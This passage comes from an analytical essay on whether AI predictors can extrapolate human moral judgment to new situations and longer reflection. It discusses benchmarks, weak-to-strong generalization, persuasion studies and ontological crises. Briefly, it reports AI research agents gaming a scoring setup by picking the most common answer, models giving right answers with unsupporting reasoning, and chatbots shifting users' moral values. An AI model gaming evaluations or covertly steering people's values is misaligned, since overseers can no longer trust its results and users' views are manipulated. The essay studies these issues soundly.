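For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new stories and buried the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at finding those features. The published stories may have been in the models' training data, and their writers had already removed most irrelevant details. An operator's log from Mira's data center would not have had those details removed.

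Lazar, one of the researchers on that study, has since co-written a paper arguing the other side. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examines MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should consider. When models wrote free-form analyses of 100 of these dilemmas, GPT-5.4 covered 68.2% of the philosophers' checklists and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 70.9%. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had, coverage rose to 88.0% and 89.0%, respectively.

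The models also listed considerations that the philosophers had left out. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. They chose these dilemmas because the philosophers' checklists seemed to contain the most unique material, so the comparison favored the humans.

This is good evidence that models can list what matters in a dilemma, though this may be easy, since even Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81.2%. In Mira's case, any of these models would surely list the stopped program, the surviving memories and the possibility of making another copy. The rules in the table share that list but give its items different weights. Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for the models' ability to reach a reasonable recommendation.

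Models can apply moral weights to new cases if someone supplies the weights. *MoralReason* (2025) started from 680 ambiguous scenarios and trained models to reason within a given moral theory. On scenarios outside the training distribution, a score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and by 0.450 for deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. But the developer had to choose the theory first. A utilitarian predictor and a deontological one may both apply their theories correctly to Mira's case and reach opposite verdicts.

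A model's verdicts can't be checked when nobody knows the right one, so some researchers want to test how the model reaches its answer. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by one of its researchers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere explains why current tests do not prove moral competence and how better ones might work. The paper argues that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. For unfamiliar situations, it may be the only evidence available.

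### Choosing the option with the highest score

The problem gets worse when a system uses the predictor to choose among plans, rather than only to judge situations that others bring to it. Suppose the system considers 1,000 plans that people would endorse equally after reflection, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. The predictor does not overrate plans in general, but the plan with the highest score is the one it overrates most, on average by about 3.2 standard deviations. With 10 plans the figure would be about 1.5, and with a million about 4.9.

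If the plans are equally good, picking the overrated one does no harm beyond making the developer expect too much of it. If they differ, selection can still help a lot. Suppose the true quality of the plans varies as much as the errors do. The winner's score is then about 4.6 standard deviations above average, half from luck and half from real quality. The plan should therefore turn out worse than its score but still much better than average.

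A predictor's errors are likely to be larger in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that of 1,000 equally good plans, 990 are familiar and rated with errors of standard deviation 1, while 10 are unfamiliar and rated with errors of standard deviation 3. One of the 10 gets the highest rating about 77% of the time, and the top-rated plan is overrated by 4.8 on average. Even if every unfamiliar plan is one unit worse than the familiar ones, one of them still gets the highest rating more than half the time. So a system that picks the top-rated plan can choose mostly from the 1% of plans where the predictor is inaccurate, even if the predictor is accurate on the other 99%.

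These assumptions are also cautious, because the 1,000 plans are just a list. A system that repeatedly revises a plan to raise its score can reach errors that no list of ordinary plans would contain.

A planner could propose typical plans of the sort people approve of, rather than search for the plan the predictor rates highest. The predictor would then mostly be applied to situations it can handle. Modern image generators similarly produce convincing faces by imitating the range of faces in their training data, whereas programs that searched for the image a classifier rated most face-like produced grotesque pictures. But the planner's proposals would stay close to what people have already done, and much of the appeal of a very capable system is that it might find something better.

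### How well current models might extend human judgment

Some alignment researchers think these concerns underrate what language models can already do. When asked about a strange moral case, a good model will reason about it at length, compare it with related cases and identify tensions between principles. Its moral sense comes from an untidy mixture of stories, arguments between people, and later training on written principles, but human moral sense has untidy origins too. One could reasonably guess that a person's verdict on some possible future, after a day's thought, would be closer to what a leading model says now than to what most other people would say after a day's thought. Nobody seems to have tested this, though people could reflect for a day, unlike for a thousand years.

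Their opponents argue that people are bad judges of how hard it is for a predictor to extend a word like "flourishing" to new cases, because people never have to do it the way a predictor does. When we ask whether an unheard-of way of life would count as human flourishing, we picture it from several angles and notice how we react, and those reactions are new evidence. The word then seems to extend easily to any case, because we apply it to whatever we end up approving of. A predictor has no such reactions and must extend the word from records of other people's reactions to other things.

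The disagreement depends partly on where moral judgment comes from. If much of it comes from culture, then a model trained on that culture's writing has most of the information needed to predict it. Concern for all sentient beings, for instance, owes a great deal to written argument, and for most of history few people felt it. Opponents answer that such arguments succeed only because they appeal to compassion, which people already have. No movement has ever formed around a goal that appeals to no existing feeling, such as making sure that trees have an even number of leaves.

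Both observations seem correct, but they don't settle whether the written record contains enough traces of compassion for a model to extend it as compassionate people would, and prediction depends on that.

Language models' training data also includes a good deal about cases like Mira's, because science fiction is full of duplicated people and readers have argued about them for decades. The example is therefore more familiar to a language model than to Delphi, and a sensible answer about Mira would not show that the model can handle situations no novelist has imagined. An ancient Egyptian scribe who had read everything in the temple library would have found nothing about organ donation or nuclear deterrence.

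There is some evidence that models are moving away from present opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' moral judgments with those of a nationally representative sample of US adults. Across all the major providers, larger and more capable models differed more from the human baseline. Most of the models also gave more weight than the public did to values associated with liberals and less to those associated with conservatives, and the study suggests that training for honesty may explain why they give little weight to loyalty. The drift could mean that models are getting closer to what people would think after reflection, but it could also come from companies' choices in training, and comparing models with present opinion cannot show which.

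Forethought, a research organization, defends the models' present judgment and also argues that we should expect AIs to make much better decisions than we do on a range of important subjects. It says that if people hand over decisions, they should choose AIs that revise their values in response to careful philosophy over ones that lock in current human values. An AI that revises its values this way would treat Mira's case as an open question, but it might not reach the conclusions people would. A developer who wants specifically human reflective endorsement would still need some reason to expect a match.

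Even some pessimists doubt that misunderstanding is the main danger. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a network's preference for simplicity helps it stay capable in new situations more than it helps it keep acting on human values.

But according to the same post, the main obstacle is not that AIs will be confused about what their supervisors want. If so, a system might contain an excellent predictor of human judgment but not act on it, which would be a serious failure but not a misprediction.

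### People in unfamiliar conditions

Describing Mira's situation to people and recording what they say would produce present judgments where there were none. Those judgments may not be a good guide to what people would endorse after long reflection, because people can judge badly in conditions they are not used to.

People's moral choices can depend on how a case is presented. Talat and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Francis and others in which people chose differently in moral dilemmas depending on whether they read about them or acted them out in virtual reality. So a survey about Mira and a simulation in which you sit at the operator's desk might yield different labels for the same act. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) builds on many psychological experiments in which morally irrelevant details shifted people's judgments, and finds a similar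 pattern in language models. In some cases, adding unpleasant but irrelevant material made a model less likely to choose the helpful act, and adding pleasant material made it more likely. Zhu and Lazar report that such shifts can exceed 30% even where the right answer is fairly clear. A predictor that learns from people may pick up this weakness from them or develop a similar one of its own.

Some good judgment may also depend on limits that people have always lived under. Someone might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before thinking about the question any further. Today he can't, so he keeps thinking and may come to see that the plan was a bad one. If he could edit his own beliefs, he would have carried it out immediately. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the related possibility that honesty and helpfulness rest on a rough balance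 of power between people, which would not exist between people and a superintelligence. Judgments about how to treat others, collected from people who need one another's cooperation, might then be a poor guide to what the same people would do or approve of without that need.

In Mira's case, the people with the most relevant experience would be other digital people, who have been copied and have seen copies deleted. Their judgments would be better informed than ours. But minds that don't object to deletion would be cheaper to run in a data center that deletes copies every day, so after some years most of the digital people available to ask would not object to it.

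## Reasoning stronger than any behind the training labels

People may also change their minds about situations they have judged many times, because they think for longer or hear a better argument. Let $h(x, t)$ be a person's verdict on situation $x$ after an amount of thought $t$, on a scale from 0 (certainly unacceptable) to 1 (certainly acceptable). A crowdworker's label is $h(x, t)$ after perhaps ten seconds of thought, while reflective endorsement is $h(x, t)$ after years or centuries. Since all the labels have small $t$, the predictor has to extrapolate to much larger $t$ as well as to new situations.

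A single number is a crude measure of thought, since someone could spend a century repeating the same arguments, but extrapolating to longer reflection is hard even if we ignore this problem.

### From minutes to years

Suppose a survey finds that the average verdict on some practice is 0.6 after one minute and 0.7 after ten. One curve through these points rises by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in time and reaches 1 after 10,000 minutes, about a week. Another levels off at 0.72, and a third peaks after a few hours and then falls to 0.1. Collecting verdicts after 100 minutes would rule out some curves, but each label would take ten times as long as a ten-minute one, and the remaining curves would still give different predictions of what people think after a year.

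The third curve is quite possible. Suppose there is a decisive objection to the practice, and a person thinking alone needs 2,000 hours on average to find it, with the same chance in every hour. The chance of finding it within ten minutes is 1 in 12,000, so a dataset of 10,000 ten-minute verdicts would contain about one person who had found the objection, and that person's label would look like noise. After 10,000 hours, more than 99% of people would have found it. Until they do, they are right to grow more confident, because failing to find an objection is some evidence that none exists.

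In mathematics, for example, Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 a limit on how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture after 80 years. The model's construction beat the conjectured growth rate by only about $10^{-38}$ in the exponent, so nobody could have noticed the difference by counting pairs in examples. A curve fitted to mathematicians' confidence over those 80 years would presumably have predicted the wrong answer.

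Expert expectations often hold up, though. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists some of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. One was that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, which experts had never seriously doubted. Another proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard many optimization problems are to solve even approximately. Many experts had doubted it. A third answered a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Someone predicting these results from expert opinion would have been right about some and wrong about others, with no obvious way to tell which in advance.

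A perfectly consistent reasoner's confidence today equals the average of the confidence they expect to have later. If they expected to be more confident tomorrow, they should be more confident already. So if further thought will settle a question, someone who is 80% sure of their answer should think there is a 20% chance of ending up on the other side. A predictor that outputs 0.8 for many such questions would be right on average, but it could not identify which fifth of them will go the other way. To do better, it would have to find some of the arguments that the person has not found yet.

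Real people are less consistent than this, so their changes of mind are partly predictable. A predictor could learn, for example, that people calm down about insults overnight. It is much less clear that the predictor could learn from such cases how a decisive objection would change people's views.

### A test with fast and slow judgments

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) seems to be the first direct attempt to extrapolate in $t$. A careful judgment may take five hours, so collecting a million of them is impractical, but thirty-second judgments are easy to collect. The project therefore aimed to train models on many fast judgments and a few slow ones. According to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organization that collaborated on the project, another aim was a system that detects when a situation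 is unfamiliar and then acts conservatively, for example by asking a person.

The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. In the first task, Fermi comparisons, they estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the second, Politifact, they estimated the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web.

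For a Fermi question, participants had 15 seconds to give a fast judgment, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. For a political statement from Politifact, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A "slow" judgment therefore came after at most four and a quarter minutes for Fermi questions and eight minutes for political statements. In all, the researchers collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 on 1,769 political statements.

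Their notation was $h(q, u, t)$, the judgment of user $u$ on question $q$ at time $t$, where $t$ is 0, 1 or 2 for fast, medium or slow. The models had to predict slow judgments and were scored by the average squared difference between their predictions and people's actual judgments. To simulate a scarcity of slow judgments, Evans and colleagues hid most of them during training. Light masking left the slow judgment for 10% of question-and-user pairs, and heavy masking left it for 3%.

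| Method | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression over time | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
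| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The regression pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a straight line through time, ignoring who answered and what the question was about. With all the slow labels, it had the lowest error on both tasks. On Fermi, heavy masking raised its error from 0.098 to 0.114, so it kept about 60% of its advantage over always guessing 50%. Matrix factorization, a technique used to recommend films from other viewers' ratings, did slightly better under heavy masking, at 0.112. But no method was accurate. An error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%.

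Evans and colleagues also scored a "clairvoyant" model that was given the right answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence. Its error on Fermi was 0.216, much worse than always guessing 50%, because many people were still unsure or wrong after four minutes. Another model, given both the right answer and people's usual confidence on questions with that answer, had an error of 0.111, still worse than the regression. Predicting what people will say after four minutes therefore requires more information than the right answers.

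Evans and colleagues say the data are unlikely to be a good testing ground for the problem. The slow judgments were too similar to the fast ones, differences in skill between participants were hard to distinguish from noise, and there were too few questions for the models of the time to learn anything useful from the wording.

The test was also easier than it may look, because the researchers drew the test set at random from the whole dataset, so the same questions and people could appear in training. They removed the test person's own medium judgment on the question, and usually the fast one, but kept other people's judgments on it, including some slow ones. The regression could do fairly well just by using those answers. Evans and colleagues point out that a model that relies on other people's judgments cannot generalize to questions nobody has answered. No slow labels are available for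 reflective endorsement, compared with the 3% available here.

Two ideas in the report come closer to the moral case. In Politifact, the "right answer" was a professional fact-checker's verdict. Evans and colleagues mention that this could be treated as a very slow judgment and used to test extrapolation beyond eight minutes, but they did not try it. They also began a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, a question that depends partly on what the researcher cares about. Too few volunteers took part.

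A current language model would understand the questions and know many of the answers, so a repeat of the study would presumably find smaller errors. But a thousand years is more than a hundred million times as long as four minutes, so we would still learn little about longer reflection unless someone paid participants to think for longer.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Other researchers have varied the labeler's ability rather than the time spent on the labels. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means training a capable model on a less capable supervisor's labels and hoping that the model surpasses the supervisor. If this works for moral judgment, a predictor trained on hasty verdicts might output the verdicts that better reasoning would lead to.

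Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

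$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only equals its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as a model trained on correct answers. For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a much larger student on science questions. The supervisor was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9%, and the model trained on correct answers 93.4%. The student therefore recovered 13.2 points of the 28.7-point gap, a PGR of 0.46.

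Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. They could raise this to nearly 80% by also rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. But on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the closest of their tasks to predicting endorsement, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

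A student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task, and because the supervisor's mistakes may be harder to learn than the right answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should copy its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero.

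"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also lists two ways in which its experiment may be too optimistic, and both are more serious for moral reflection. GPT-4 had probably not learned much about how small language models go wrong, so it could not easily imitate their errors. Future models will know a great deal about how people judge, including when they are in a hurry. GPT-4 had also read large amounts of text by people who could do the tasks well, so the labels only had to bring out something it had already seen, but no such text exists by people who have completed the long reflection.

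In later experiments, the gains often disappeared when the data changed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label damaged ones. On 11 of 19 kinds of damage, the strong model trained on these labels did worse than its weak supervisor. Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several weak supervisors and having the strong model learn which ones to rely on. This works if some supervisors are better than others, but it would not remove a mistake they all share, and people living at the same time may well share moral mistakes.

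Extra confidence can also hurt performance. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Lang and colleagues found that three of six existing methods left the student below its GPT-2 supervisor, including the one that had worked well for Burns and colleagues. Their own method uses the strong model's answer on questions the model can probably answer correctly, and the weak label otherwise. It did better, but they needed questions with known answers to train the model to identify which ones it can answer.

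In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much weak labels and a change of data hurt performance. They trained reward models on one set of human preferences and tested them on others. With the simplest training method, the models fell short of the ceiling by about 1 point on average on the familiar preferences and 6.4 points on unfamiliar ones. Only 1.15 of those 6.4 points came from the weak labels, and the rest would have remained even with correct training labels. So even if a developer could collect a few thousand reflective verdicts on everyday quarrels, a predictor trained on them might still do badly on other subjects.

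The best result so far came from AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which it had not been designed for. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding.

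*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reports a test of one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method, which had scored 0.78 on the original chat task, estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example and relies more on the strong model's own opinion where the teacher seems unreliable. A developer would want to do something similar with hasty moral verdicts. But the method gained only 0.5 points on the production model, which is within the noise, because the strong model's own preferences about the examples were too faint to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit those preferences well enough, having tried only one simple way of asking.

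*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) similarly finds that the success of training by trial and error depends largely on what the model had before this training began. Some models quickly learned to give correct answers with reasoning that did not support them, and these models generalized badly. On the training cases, a moral predictor might likewise give the verdicts people would reach after reflection, but for reasons that fail on other cases.

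### The need for correct answers

Every term in the formula for PGR is an accuracy, so nobody can compute it without correct answers. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that people will not have correct answers for tasks they cannot evaluate. They used correct answers anyway to study the problem, and checked their methods against those answers many times during development. Anthropic's agents could not see the correct labels, but a server that held them returned a score for every attempt. Without those labels, the agents would have had no way to tell a method that scores 0.97 from one that scores 0.23.

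Correct answers would help even in deciding when to stop training. When the student is much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rises and then falls as it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when accuracy peaked improved PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but Burns and colleagues call this cheating because finding the peak requires the correct answers. A developer training a model to predict reflective endorsement would see its agreement with present labels keep rising after its predictions had started to get worse.

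Researchers could develop methods on tasks that have answers, which Anthropic calls "crisp", and then use them on "fuzzy" tasks, which don't. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method would carry over. This may be the best plan available, and a method that worked on fifty very different crisp tasks would deserve some trust on a fuzzy one. But the method that scored 0.94 on mathematics scored half that on coding, a drop Anthropic could detect only because the coding task had answers.

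The agents also found ways to cheat. One used the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers spotted and disqualified this. A predictor of moral judgments that learned to pick the most common answer would reproduce present opinion and get excellent scores on every test anyone could run.

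### Being persuaded and being right to be persuaded

Nobody can wait a thousand years for people to find the best arguments, but a capable AI might find some of them now. The developer could show people these arguments, record whether they change their minds, and train the predictor on the results. The labels would be based on reasoning those people would not have come up with themselves.

However, people's first response to an argument can differ from what they would conclude after testing it. Suppose somebody says hurting fish is fine because nobody can prove that fish feel pain. A listener might agree at first, then realize an hour later that nobody can strictly prove that other people feel pain either, so the argument would also excuse hurting people. Or suppose an argument has ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true. A reader may accept every step and then the conclusion, although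 the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%.

Training on immediate reactions cannot teach a model to distinguish good arguments from equally persuasive bad ones. If two arguments each convince 60% of readers immediately, they receive the same labels, even if after a year of testing 55% of readers would still accept the first and only 5% the second. A system that searches for the argument with the best predicted reaction could therefore choose either.

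People's opinions right after a persuasive conversation can differ greatly from their opinions months later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation, but by only 1.9 points when people were asked again 5 to 10 months later. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate study of charitable donations, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. A predictor trained on people's answers right after the conversation would have badly overestimated the lasting change in their attitudes.

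This does not mean that most of the arguments were bad, because people forget good arguments too, and few of the participants can have spent those months testing what they had heard. A lasting change does not prove that an argument was good either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that people's moral judgments moved towards whatever goal the researchers had given a chatbot, and that the effect lasted at least two weeks. If a chatbot can move people in the direction its operator chooses, a lasting change is weak evidence that the direction was right.

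Someone who is testing an argument looks for objections and is willing to find them, whereas a persuader selects what to mention. This difference affects which arguments a person hears, and so what they end up believing. A skeptic might reply that testing an argument just means being persuaded by more speakers. That is partly right, because people who test an argument end up believing whatever survives the objections they happened to meet. But a model that predicts what people would endorse after reflection still has to estimate where testing would lead them, even though their reactions to persuasion are far easier to collect.

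### A proof checker for moral arguments

In mathematics, people can now rely on arguments that they could not have found and do not yet understand. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its results, hardly anyone understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the proof impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". But it came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Aaronson describes a proof that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read every line or find the argument convincing, because Lean can check it.

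Lean could also check some moral arguments, such as this one about Mira, the digital person with two copies: deleting a copy harms nobody if another copy survives; another copy survives; so deleting this one harms nobody. The conclusion follows from the premises. But people who disagree about Mira disagree about the first premise, and someone who finds the conclusion monstrous will take the argument as a reason to reject that premise. Lean could show that they cannot accept both premises and deny the conclusion, but not whether they should reject a premise or accept the conclusion.

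Mathematicians mostly avoid this difficulty because they agree on what to assume. Even so, people must still judge whether a formal statement matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the October results had complete Lean certificates, and it treats this match as a separate check. An expert can check a theorem about points in the plane with some careful reading, but translating a claim about harm or consent into a formal language would require settling much of what people disagree about.

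Another candidate is a model trained to judge arguments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) surveys ways to score a model's work without a person checking each piece. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare answers or run tests. For open-ended questions, developers use learned reward models or language models as judges, and Yang and colleagues call the resulting scores proxies for the real objective. A judge trained on human ratings of moral arguments would learn from people who had read each argument for a few minutes, so its verdicts would need the same extrapolation in $t$.

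A judge trained on mathematics and science might still be useful, since it could learn to notice a missing step or a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. Those skills probably carry over to ethics, where they would help it reject many bad arguments. They would help less in predicting which of two carefully reasoned positions people would endorse after long reflection.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as a question about philosophy in general. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he describes philosophy as central to how we extend our concepts and practices to new situations. He argues that AIs will need to be good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposed to do it. He allows that ethics may be especially hard to evaluate, and may be partly specific to humans instead of objectively correct. If ethics is specific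 to humans, an AI could reason better than any person and still be unable to certify a moral argument by its own standards, because the argument has to hold up when people test it. Philosophers have long tested arguments this way by publishing objections to one another, and they still disagree about questions such as whether it is wrong to eat fish.

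## Concepts that divide or change during reflection

Until the middle of the twentieth century, doctors almost never had to decide whether a person dies when the heart stops or when the brain does, because one soon followed the other. Unless someone restarts a stopped heart, the brain runs out of oxygen and stops for good within minutes. When the brain stops, breathing stops too, and the heart soon after. Then hospitals began using mechanical ventilators, which can keep oxygen reaching the heart after the brain has permanently stopped. A patient in this state is warm and has a pulse, but will never wake up or breathe unaided. Heart-lung machines let a surgeon stop a patient's heart for an hour while keeping the brain alive, and the patient may go home a week later.

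Suppose someone in 1940 had trained a model on a million judgments by doctors about whether a patient was dead. The model would have done very well on held-out cases. The doctors were right about nearly all of these patients, and longer thought would not have changed their verdicts. But ventilators later made it possible for a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. The labels would not help decide whether such a patient was dead, because doctors had used the word for patients who had lost both heartbeat and brain function.

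In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death. Most US states later adopted laws that count either this or the permanent loss of circulation and breathing as death, but people continued to disagree. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead because her brain had stopped working. Her family moved her, still on a ventilator, to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to declaring death on this basis. New Jersey issued a second death certificate for her in 2018.

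### What the old labels leave open

Suppose one rule counts patients as dead when the heart has stopped for good, and another when the brain has. In every training case, both have stopped or neither has, so the two rules give the labels the same probability. Write $L$ for all the labels together. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{heart rule}\mid L)}{P(\text{brain rule}\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid\text{heart rule})}{P(L\mid\text{brain rule})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{heart rule})}{P(\text{brain rule})}=\frac{P(\text{heart rule})}{P(\text{brain rule})}.$$

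Someone who starts at even odds between the two rules is still at even odds after a million labels. Each label can carry up to one bit of information about whether the patient is dead, but these labels carry zero bits about which rule the doctors were following. A single verdict on a ventilated patient, from a doctor who follows one of the two rules and never makes mistakes, would carry one bit and identify the rule. If the doctor makes a mistake 10% of the time, the verdict carries about 0.53 bits and moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the rule it matches.

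The doctors may also have had no rule for cases where only one of the two, heart or brain, has stopped working. That hypothesis fits the old labels equally well, so nobody can tell from the labels whether such a rule existed.

People who hear about Mira, the digital person with two copies, at least have words for her body, her memories and the possibility of copying her again. By contrast, medical records from 1900 had no entry for the brain's electrical activity, which nobody measured in a human until the 1920s. A patient on a ventilator with no such activity would have appeared in those records simply as a patient with a pulse.

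### Splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has tried to describe this kind of change in general terms. In his account, a model of the world has three parts: a set of features $F$, such as pressure and temperature; a set of environments $E$ where the model works; and a probability distribution $Q$ for predicting some features from others. A *refinement* is a better model that covers at least the same environments. A map $q$ takes environments in the new model to environments in the old one by dropping the new distinctions, so several new environments may correspond to a single old one.

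For example, the ideal gas law treats one mole of any gas in a one-liter container at 300 kelvin as the same environment, with a predicted pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation divides this environment into many by adding features of the particular gas, such as how much room its molecules take up. It predicts 24.3 atmospheres for nitrogen and 22.1 for carbon dioxide.

Now suppose people had a value, written as a reward $R$, that used only the old features. A version $R^*$ for the new model has to agree with it wherever the old model applied:

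$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)).$$

A value has splintered if it has several natural versions that disagree about environments outside the old model's range. The old rule for "dead" has two such versions, the heart rule and the brain rule.

Refining a concept can also leave our values intact. When doctors discovered blood types, "blood" divided into several kinds, but people still wanted to stop wounds from bleeding. But a single odd object can make two instructions that used to match give different results. Armstrong imagines a factory that sorts a billion smooth red cubes from a trillion furry blue eggs. If one furry red cube turns up, "count the red things" and "count the smooth things" no longer give the same total.

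The definition includes the word "natural" because anyone can invent a version of a value that agrees with the old one on everything except one particular object. If these versions counted, every value would splinter all the time. Armstrong appeals to simplicity to exclude them but admits that he has not made this precise, and what counts as simple depends on which features one starts with.

He and Rebecca Gorman later distinguished four terms. *Model splintering* happens when the features and concepts of one model break down in another. *Value splintering* happens when this makes a value, goal or reward stop being well defined. *Concept extrapolation* means carrying a concept over into the new model, and *value extrapolation* means doing this for a value or goal.

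Armstrong gives "honor" as an example of a value that has already splintered. People in honor cultures would probably have called it one definite thing, but it covered reputation, keeping one's word, chastity, vengeance and the precedence due to rank. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had been able to program an AI to increase people's honor. Telling Homer to use modern concepts instead would only postpone the problem, because ours may splinter too. Happy people today usually have friends, good health, a sense of who they are and experiences that follow on from one another. If future minds have only some of these, Armstrong thinks people will have to choose whether to count them as happy. He still thinks some answers are clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

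### Translating a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already named Armstrong's problem an ontological crisis. An *ontology* is an agent's model of what exists. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by how atoms move. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Before it can plan, it needs a way to score states of the room in the new model.

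De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings. These stay the same when the agent's theory changes, but they are only a proxy for what people wanted to happen in the world, and the agent might tamper with the sensor. He proposes a translation $\phi$ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can score a new state $s$ by the old utility of $\phi(s)$. The translation may be uncertain, matching one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. A program looks for the translations, in both directions, that let the old and new models best reproduce each other's predictions about what the agent will observe and how states follow one another.

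He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

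But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. It is hard to believe that, under the old goal, standing in the middle of a longer corridor would really be half as good as standing on the second square.

The method would presumably also give an intermediate value to a patient on a ventilator who has a pulse, like the living, but is permanently unconscious, like the dead. Because it uses only how states behave and what the sensors show, it leaves out people's reasons for caring whether someone is dead, such as knowing when to grieve, when a surgeon may take the heart for a transplant, and when a widow may remarry. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. He also points out that people go through ontological crises, and suggests studying how they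 reinterpret their values when this happens.

### Black cats and white dogs

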